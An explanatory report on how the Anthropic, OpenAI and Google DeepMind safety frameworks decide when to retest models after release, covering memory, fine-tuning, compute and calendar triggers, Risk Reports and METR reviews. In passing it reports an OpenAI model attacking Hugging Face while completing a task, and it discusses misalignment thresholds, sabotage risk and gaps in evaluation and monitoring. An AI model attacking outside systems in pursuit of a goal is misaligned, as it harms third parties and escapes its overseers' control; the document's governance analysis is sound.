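# How the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks treat memory, personalization and updates after release

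## What do these frameworks promise, and how can an AI system change after release?

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Severe" means harm on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the chat assistant Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework.

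METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

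The companies adopted their safety frameworks voluntarily, and each writes its own text, picks its own thresholds and amends both when it sees fit. California's Senate Bill 53, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, now requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds, though the developer still defines them. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as that framework's foundation, with internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

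The three companies revise their frameworks at very different rates. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the fifth version since February. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the newest of the four versions listed in the company's *Our approach to safety*. OpenAI still works under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, but will probably replace it soon. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, while trying to complete a task. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. A month later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants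 before any large training run continues. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no successor to version 2 among its entries from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

### The cycle all three share

The three frameworks use different terms for much the same procedure. A company names a threat, sets a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required), tests the model against that threshold, applies the safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

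A named threat describes a plausible path from a model to a catastrophe. Three recur across the industry: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research at the level of an expert. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits OpenAI's list to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI left persuasion off the list and handles it under other policies, while Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. This difference is directly relevant to systems that adapt to one person.

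The frameworks define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In Anthropic's version 2.2, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In Google DeepMind's version 3.0, it was uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI also has a more serious threshold, Critical, for capabilities that open an unprecedented new route to severe harm.

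Testing has to find the most a model can do, because an attacker will try to find it too. In this process, called elicitation, evaluators try better prompts, add tools, and sometimes train the model further. They may also leave a gap, called a safety buffer, between the model's measured ability and the threshold to cover any abilities it gains before the next test.

The safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures protect against theft of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Deployment measures, such as software that screens questions and answers, stop users from drawing on a dangerous ability. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

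OpenAI went through most of this cycle publicly in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after several days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. The pause came before any release because a Critical model needs safeguards during development. On 1 September, with more evidence, the company concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

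Anthropic's policy now fits the cycle less closely than it did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic (2026) describes its main instruments as roadmaps of safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. The rewrite kept the thresholds, though Anthropic reworded two of them that spring. Unlike a decision about one model before launch, a report on every deployed model could in principle cover changes that happen after release.

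### What can change once the public has the model

A released version is normally one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights (*w*) at one point in training. Apart from some randomness, the model's answer is a function *f*(*w*, *c*) of those weights and the context (*c*), which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the product's standing instructions and anything the software has looked up. A developer can change *w* by training, or leave *w* alone and change *c* or the scaffold, the software that assembles *c*, offers the model tools and runs it in steps. Before release, evaluators test particular combinations of weights, context and scaffold. The table lists six common ways the product in use then differs from what they tested. All the examples except the first are illustrations.

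| Change after release | Everyday example | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint under the same product name | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, July and August versions | Change |
| Customer fine-tuning | A shop trains a rented model on its old support emails so that it answers in the house style | Change, in the customer's version |
| Rolling retraining | The maker of a code-completion tool retrains it every week on the suggestions that programmers accepted | Change again and again |
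| Saved memories and search over past chats | A user mentions a nut allergy once, and months later the assistant leaves nuts out of a recipe | Stay fixed |
| Notes and skills an agent writes for itself | A coding agent keeps a file on how to build and test one firm's software | Stay fixed |
| New tool or scaffold | A chat assistant gains a web browser | Stay fixed |

Users may not notice a new checkpoint, because the model's name may stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), covers an update of 6 August 2026 that gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and ChatGPT Work kept the old one. Two models then shared a name, and OpenAI distinguished them by month. Their predecessor in ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already been updated in May and June under the same name. On a test with simulated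 conversations about self-harm, the share of its replies that followed OpenAI's policy was 0.839 at first, 0.852 after the May update and 0.967 after the June update. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901. Scores like these vary somewhat from run to run, and they measure everyday safety rather than risks from weapons or cyberattacks.

Such updates have become routine, partly because they now take fewer resources. When OpenAI released version 2 of its framework, it said that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that its testing would have to keep up.

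Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, changes the model for one customer and leaves everyone else's as it was. Often the service trains a small set of extra weights that is used alongside the originals. The customer chooses the data, so the developer may know little about what the new version has learned. Rolling retraining can replace a model before evaluators finish testing it, for example if the weights change every week and a thorough evaluation takes three weeks.

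The remaining changes in the table leave *w* unchanged. Persistent memory is information that the product stores outside the weights and supplies to the model in later sessions. In the simplest design, the software keeps a list of short statements about the user and adds it to the context of each new conversation. With search over past chats, the software first selects old passages that seem relevant, then adds those. Either design can produce personalization, a change in how the system behaves toward one user. An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools, can also record procedures, such as which command failed last time, which order of steps worked, or a small program worth reusing. People in the field often call these saved procedures skills. Engineers use the term "continual learning" both for growing stores like these and for weights that keep changing during deployment.

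New tools and scaffolds let a model act on more things, even when the model itself doesn't change. In a mild example, the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol added a slider that lets paying users choose how much effort the model spends on a reply. OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities at the maximum setting, so the results should hold at lower settings too, but memory has no maximum setting at which to run such tests.

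Whether changes after release can push a product past a threshold depends partly on what the threshold describes. If it describes a model, and "model" means the weights, then saved notes can't make a product cross it, however many there are. OpenAI's wording is broader, since its capability thresholds concern what "an AI system" might do or help someone do. One way for a model to reach Critical in biology is if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment and have it make a biological threat without human help. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 referred to "models or systems", while Anthropic's version 2.2 referred to the model.

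### A launch has a date, and what builds up afterwards has none

A company switches on a memory feature on a particular day, after a team has built it and managers have approved it. Someone could delay the launch until evaluators have tried the feature, so a rule that calls for tests before a major launch can apply to it.

Suppose the feature launches on 1 March. Every user's store is empty, so the product behaves almost as it did in February. By December, one user has never opened the feature, while another has run an agent daily, and it has filled hundreds of pages with notes on her company's network. In the notation above, evaluators in March could test *f*(*w*, *c*) with an empty store or one they had invented. By December, the context differs for each user and grows daily, so each user in effect has a different version of the product, although the developer has released no updates since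 the launch.

Accumulated state can be tested, but someone has to decide to do it and choose when. They must fill a memory store with realistic material, or let an agent work long enough to fill its own, and then rerun the evaluations with that material in place. Fine-tuning partly shares this problem because the customer chooses when to run each training job, although the logs record when it starts and ends.

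### Five kinds of reassessment trigger

A reassessment trigger is an event, date or judgment that requires a company to assess a model again. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA contain some rule on when or how often to evaluate. The later sections sort the rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into five kinds.

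1. A compute trigger takes effect when training has used some multiple of an earlier amount of computing. The usual measure is effective compute, which adjusts the raw quantity for better algorithms so that models trained by different methods fit on one scale. The earliest frameworks relied on such multiples.

2. A checkpoint trigger takes effect when the developer produces or releases a new saved version, however little the training cost. OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are the sort of assessment that such a rule would demand.

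3. A calendar trigger takes effect after a fixed interval. Anthropic's first policy set three months, and in October 2024 the company lengthened this to six so that evaluators would not have to rush their elicitation. A date needs nobody to notice that anything has changed. It does need evaluators who test the product as people now use it, because the bare model with an empty memory will give much the same results as last time.

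4. A judged capability gain takes effect when the company concludes that a model has become notably more able. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one, and in February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6. The company decides what counts as clearly. In the same announcement Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds, on automated AI research, already took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

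5. Changed deployment conditions cover the cases in which the weights stay put and something around them moves: new tools, a wider public, weaker safeguards, fresh evidence of misuse. OpenAI's commitment to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges belongs here, although a company can review its safeguards without testing the model again.

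## How did the first versions decide when to test again?

The first versions of all three frameworks tied new tests to a set multiple of effective compute, and two also set a time limit. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to test its models for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also committed to test every three months to monitor "fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

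Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer because it wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six below the level that worried the company. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units triggers no warning, and the next test is due at 396. That is still below 600, which leaves some room to keep training while the evaluators work. With an eightfold interval, the model could have reached 792 units before the next test.

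OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller compute multiple for triggering tests and no fixed interval between them. OpenAI committed to running evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its evaluators also had to send a monthly report to leadership and the board, but they could base it on existing results.

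Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had the loosest numbers. The company was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't say how large. By the arithmetic above, the buffer would have had to be larger than sixfold.

| Version | In force | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger |
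|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 to October 2024 | 4 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to February 2026 | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 to April 2025 | More than 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 to February 2025 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months (an aim) |

### How developers estimate effective compute

In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in technique. If a new model is trained with twice as many arithmetic operations as the old one and a method that is twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as large.

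Developers infer a method's efficiency from performance because they can't measure it directly. They train a series of models of increasing size with one fixed method and record each model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In the simplest case, the loss falls along a smooth curve, *L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. They then measure a new model's loss and calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. If the old model's loss is *L*₀ and the new one's is *L*₁, this is the old model's compute multiplied by (*L*₀/*L*₁)^(1/*b*).

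In an invented example where every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%, *b* is about 0.046 and a fourfold increase cuts the loss by about 6%. A 5% cut would correspond to a 3.1-fold increase in compute, and a 7% cut to a 4.9-fold increase. Small errors in measuring the loss can therefore determine whether a fourfold trigger has taken effect.

The test material matters too, since a model may improve faster at coding than at general prose. By version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

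### Retraining by 1%, and adding a memory

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with compute *C*, then trains it further using another 1% of *C*. If the method hasn't changed, effective compute rises to about 1.01 times its old value, and the loss on the invented curve above falls by about 0.05%.

Even if a developer repeated the exercise every week, adding 1% of the original compute each time, the total would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to double and reach OpenAI's trigger. It would take 300 weeks, or almost six years, to quadruple and reach Anthropic's, and 500 weeks, or more than nine years, to reach Google DeepMind's trigger of six times the original.

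A memory store never reaches the compute threshold for retesting, because it adds no training compute. The multiple stays at 1 however many notes the store holds.

These multiples track what the developer spent on training, and ability can grow much faster than spending. Anthropic allowed for this from the start when it defined which models would need ASL-3, its next tier of safeguards. The definition covered what a model could do either immediately or with post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic also thought that someone could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it within that same 1%.

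Developers estimate effective compute from performance, but the suggested measurement mostly misses such gains, because loss on a set of test texts is a poor guide to how well a model uses tools or finishes a long task. The 2023 definition does count improvements in fine-tuning techniques, so by that definition a round of retraining that used little compute but made a model much better could score well above 1.01. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track the metric during pretraining, the large initial run, which ends before any fine-tuning or use of memory.

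### What the calendar clause could catch

Anthropic used elapsed time as a rough substitute for measuring the effect of these improvements. In version 2.2, it explained that it had no metric that could estimate the effect more precisely. When the interval ran out, a test was due even if compute had risen by only 1% or not at all. Evaluators would then use the best techniques available, including any invented since the last round. The calendar clause was therefore the only numerical trigger that a new memory feature or retraining that used little compute could realistically set off.

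Neither version of the clause names memory, so whether it covered memory depends on how one reads a few broad words. In 2023 Anthropic wrote "tooling" and then "etc", and its list of post-training techniques elsewhere in the policy included scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. The October 2024 version referred to "post-training enhancements", which Anthropic later described as a broad category that included better prompting and agent scaffolding. Memory software assembles part of the model's context, so it easily counts as scaffolding, and Anthropic probably meant these tests to detect improvements such as the launch of a memory feature.

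The contents of the memory are harder to fit under the clause, which was about progress in methods. The notes that one customer's agent has gathered over nine months aren't a method, so evaluators could have met the requirement by testing the newest memory software with nothing stored in it.

Google DeepMind's clause was narrower because it covered only "fine-tuning progress". On a plain reading, a better scaffold or a new memory feature would not have counted. OpenAI's promise was wide enough to include both because it covered any non-trivial change in capability after training. But it set no date for testing, so OpenAI would test only after someone there suspected a change.

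Anthropic's first version was also unclear about which models stayed on the three-month schedule. The commitment applied "during model training and fine-tuning", which might exclude a released model that Anthropic had stopped training. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a deployed model, it planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The later wording in version 2.1 was clearer and applied Anthropic's preliminary assessments to "both new and existing models, as needed".

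### From three months to six

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests and divided testing into two stages. Under the wording of versions 2.1 and 2.2, a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through comprehensive testing. Anthropic defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided otherwise. Anthropic later applied this standard to Claude Opus 4.1.

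A model that met the standard went on to a comprehensive assessment. Evaluators had to map the likely threats, run tests, try to elicit as much from the model as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. Anthropic said all this should "ideally" finish within about a month.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The company's review of its first year under the policy offers some support for this. One set of evaluations finished three days late, and some left out standard elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is, so two careful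 rounds a year may well be better than four hurried ones. Anthropic could also have hired more evaluators and kept the three-month interval.

Critics raised several objections, the most obvious being the length of the gap between tests. Somebody could invent a much better scaffold the day after a round of testing ended. Under version 1.0, the next evaluation would be due within three months. Under version 2.0, six months could pass before the next comprehensive assessment was due, and the work might then take another month.

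The new deadline was also less definite. Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" without saying how often, and critics wanted a clear commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Anthropic probably intended roughly that, but an outsider would have found it hard to show that the company had missed a deadline.

A third objection concerns models close to a threshold. A result from five months ago is reassuring if the model was far below the threshold and progress is slow, but much less so otherwise. One alternative is to test the final version of every model before release, although this delays launches and gives companies a reason to hurry the tests. In its first policy, Anthropic had suggested that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent evaluation, for example at every doubling of effective compute. Its models were all still on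 the lower tier of safeguards when it lengthened the interval, so the change didn't contradict that suggestion. Still, six months was a long interval to keep as models improved, and Anthropic left it unchanged in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

The October 2024 revision removed two other numbers that had helped make the schedule safe: the sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic said that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Both points are reasonable, but they make a longer interval harder to defend. If nobody knows how large the buffer should be, it is hard to know whether six months of improvements could take a model past a threshold. Anthropic relied on informal forecasts instead, and left some headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model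 in the months after testing. It conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

### When each company dropped its numbers

Google DeepMind was the first to change its rule. On 4 February 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both the sixfold multiple and the three-month interval with an intention to evaluate the company's most powerful models "regularly", and to evaluate any of these models that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities". The section on assessing models gives no reason for the change. Google DeepMind had planned to have version 1.0 fully working by early 2025, so it may hardly have used the original numbers.

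The new text left more room for memory. Google DeepMind said that its evaluators would try to equip models with suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations", so that the tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with the models. Memory could count as an augmentation, whereas it had no obvious place under "fine-tuning progress". But the company dropped the deadline for such a test.

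Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which replaced the beta on 15 April 2025, dropped the twofold compute trigger. The closest OpenAI came to explaining the change was a remark at the time about improving models without major new training runs. A compute multiple would miss many such improvements, but OpenAI didn't present the remark as a reason for dropping the trigger.

Anthropic kept its numerical triggers the longest. The fourfold compute multiple and the six-month interval both lasted until version 3.0 replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026. In its changelog, Anthropic gives no specific reason for removing either trigger and links to a separate account of its thinking. The current policy has no compute multiple, but it still sets a schedule, with Risk Reports due every three to six months.

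## What does Anthropic's policy require when a released model changes?

When a released model changes, Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, may require the company to publish an analysis of the risks, but it doesn't require a new round of tests. Until February 2026, the policy called for comprehensive testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic also promised in its first policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

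That version was still the newest in mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August 2026 Risk Report. Another revision may follow. Anthropic has told investors it is considering an update to preserve human control over model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

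### How old a Risk Report can be

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers a model used only internally if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either through misalignment (the model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) or through automating AI research. The report automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

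An update to a public model can take as long as the interval between Risk Reports plus about 30 days to appear in one, because a report can leave out changes made after its coverage date. The longest wait is four months on the fastest schedule and seven on the slowest. Anthropic published its August report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, and the next is due by 14 February 2027, so an update made on 16 July could go seven months without appearing in a Risk Report. The commentator thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

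If Anthropic releases a version after one report's coverage date and replaces it before the next, no report has to cover that version, because it was public on neither date. Each report must review decisions made between reports to deploy in-scope models internally, but there is no such rule for public models. Major releases come with a system card anyway, so the gap mainly affects updates too small to get one.

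For each model covered, Anthropic must document its evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place and anything else material to the risk. It must then discuss whether it has crossed its capability thresholds and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The policy sets no maximum age for test results, so evaluators could meet the requirement by reusing scores from a model's launch, when every user's memory store was empty. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, which makes sense for two nearly identical checkpoints if someone has checked that they are similar.

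### Two triggers between reports

Anthropic must also publish an analysis of an individual model in two circumstances. It refined these rules in May 2026, in version 3.3.

The first requirement applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Version 2.2 of the policy defined "notably more capable" numerically, but version 3.4 gives no numerical definition of "significantly more capable". The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. On a literal reading, that analysis need only have covered one of the policy's main subjects: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research.

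Under its policy, Anthropic compares a changed model with the most capable model analysed so far, not with the previous version of the same product, so a small model can improve a great deal without requiring a new analysis. On a hypothetical scale where the strongest analysed model scores 100, a small model could go from 60 to 95 without requiring one.

The strongest model could also improve in small steps without triggering the rule. At 3% a month, it would be about 43% more capable after a year (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43). If Anthropic published a short analysis of each update, each new version would be only 3% ahead of the last one analysed, and perhaps never "significantly" ahead. If it published nothing, every new version would be compared with the same earlier one, and the trigger would become harder to avoid as the gap grew. The rule therefore limits how far a model can drift without any public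 analysis, but the policy doesn't set a minimum depth for the analyses that reset the comparison.

The second trigger concerns models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of determining that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed. Because this rule compares risks rather than capabilities, wider access or weaker monitoring could in principle trigger it, as could better training. However, there is no deadline for making the determination.

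| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| The passage of time | Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Public release of a model judged significantly more capable than all those analysed | Analysis of that model's risks | On release |
| Judgment that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than all those analysed | Analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days |
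| Noteworthy change to a safeguard described in a Risk Report | Account of the change | Generally in the next Risk Report |

### "AI systems" in the thresholds, "models" in the triggers

Two of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one concerns automated research. The description of each threshold begins with the words "AI systems", but both off-cycle triggers refer to "a model". The policy defines neither term.

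The difference matters for memory because an AI system, in ordinary usage, includes the software and stored data around the weights, so it could cross a threshold because of its notes alone. The misalignment threshold depends even more on circumstances. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and a company can extend that access in an afternoon.

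If "model" means only the weights, stored notes can't set off either trigger. A broader definition is of limited help. The first trigger applies when Anthropic deploys a model, and a growing memory store isn't a deployment. The second requires a model to pose greater risks than the models Anthropic has already analysed. If Anthropic has already analysed the model in question, it is one of those models, and it can't pose greater risks than itself.

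Anthropic could avoid this last problem by comparing the model's present risks with the risks it described earlier. That reading fits the rule's purpose, since an off-cycle analysis is meant to explain how a model's capabilities and propensities change earlier analyses. The drafters also may not have intended a sharp distinction in their choice of words, since Anthropic restates its automated-research threshold in terms of what "our models" could do.

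If the narrow reading holds, Anthropic would address a threshold crossed through memory in its next Risk Report, months later, rather than in a separate analysis. The report's scope is wide enough to include this, because it covers Anthropic's "models and actions", and launching a memory feature is an action. It is unclear, though, whether anyone would measure what the stored notes add.

### Changes to safeguards, and who decides

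A product can also become more dangerous if its protections weaken. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones. The company also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

The August report disclosed a large deviation. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Outsiders would probably never have learned of this without a public report, but they learned of it four months after the gap had closed, and Anthropic can report only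 the deviations it notices.

This duty covers only some of the risks that memory creates. Anthropic would have to report a new feature that passed stored notes to the model without the usual screening, because the feature would weaken a safeguard. But if the classifiers still screened everything, Anthropic would have no deviation to report, even if the notes made the model much more capable.

Anthropic's leadership makes nearly all these judgments. Its experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is adequate and how to proceed with deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when a major part of Anthropic's case is that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already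 pose. The two off-cycle triggers refer to the decision-maker only as "we", although the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret and apply the policy when that requires judgment.

The Trust can request an external review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. Roughly once a year, a third party also examines whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. For example, this third party could confirm that Anthropic published an analysis 29 days after a determination, but it would have no obvious reason to ask why the determination had taken four months.

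### The separate framework for California

Where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Senate Bill 53, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not adopt any trigger from that framework.

Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The compliance framework should therefore contain some rule about updates, though the developer sets the threshold and the rule would cover disclosure, not necessarily new tests. The rule might not cover a growing memory store, which modifies the product but arguably not the model.

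The framework may add less for models that stay inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the 30-day rule in the voluntary policy is the main requirement for those models.

### The August report and its reviewers

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its discussion of misalignment on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model. It groups all the other models in a separate section of about a page, as Anthropic is free to do. The report didn't have to include Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date.

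Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. The one most relevant to updates is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", though this concerns bigger models more than small updates or stored notes. Accumulated memory fits better under what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, because a memory store is part of the context. Anthropic judged the expected harm from unknown severe cases to be low. That judgment will hold for a long-running memory only if the evidence behind it includes such contexts.

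METR reviewed parts of this report and of the one before it. Its findings bear mainly on timing and on how firm a "determination" can be. For the February report, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to tell strong models apart. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge what its models could do. Sixteen opinions are a thin basis for deciding whether one model is *significantly* beyond another, although staff who use a model every day may well judge its abilities better than a saturated test can measure them.

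By August the question had become whether AI was doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is one way to meet the threshold for automated research. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the unredacted report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate of just under two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in that report.

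METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date.

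The delay came partly from METR combining the review with an 11-week investigation, in which it saw internal data and interviewed staff. A quicker review was possible with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal report and was published on 20 October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in the longer investigation.

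Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. His reason for the redactions is serious, but they leave outsiders unable to judge whether a determination came late.

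METR also found that the models in use inside Anthropic were well ahead of those on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists two more unreleased models after Model 2, with training completed between August and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These informal estimates measure productivity rather than risk. Still, the 30-day rule is meant for models like these, and whether it applies to them depends on what Anthropic determines.

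### What Anthropic activated in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Eight days later, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of the story. That part is most likely the measures that the policy attaches to this threshold.

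Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company might "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

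Measurement alone could hardly settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the filing, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said it made its determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

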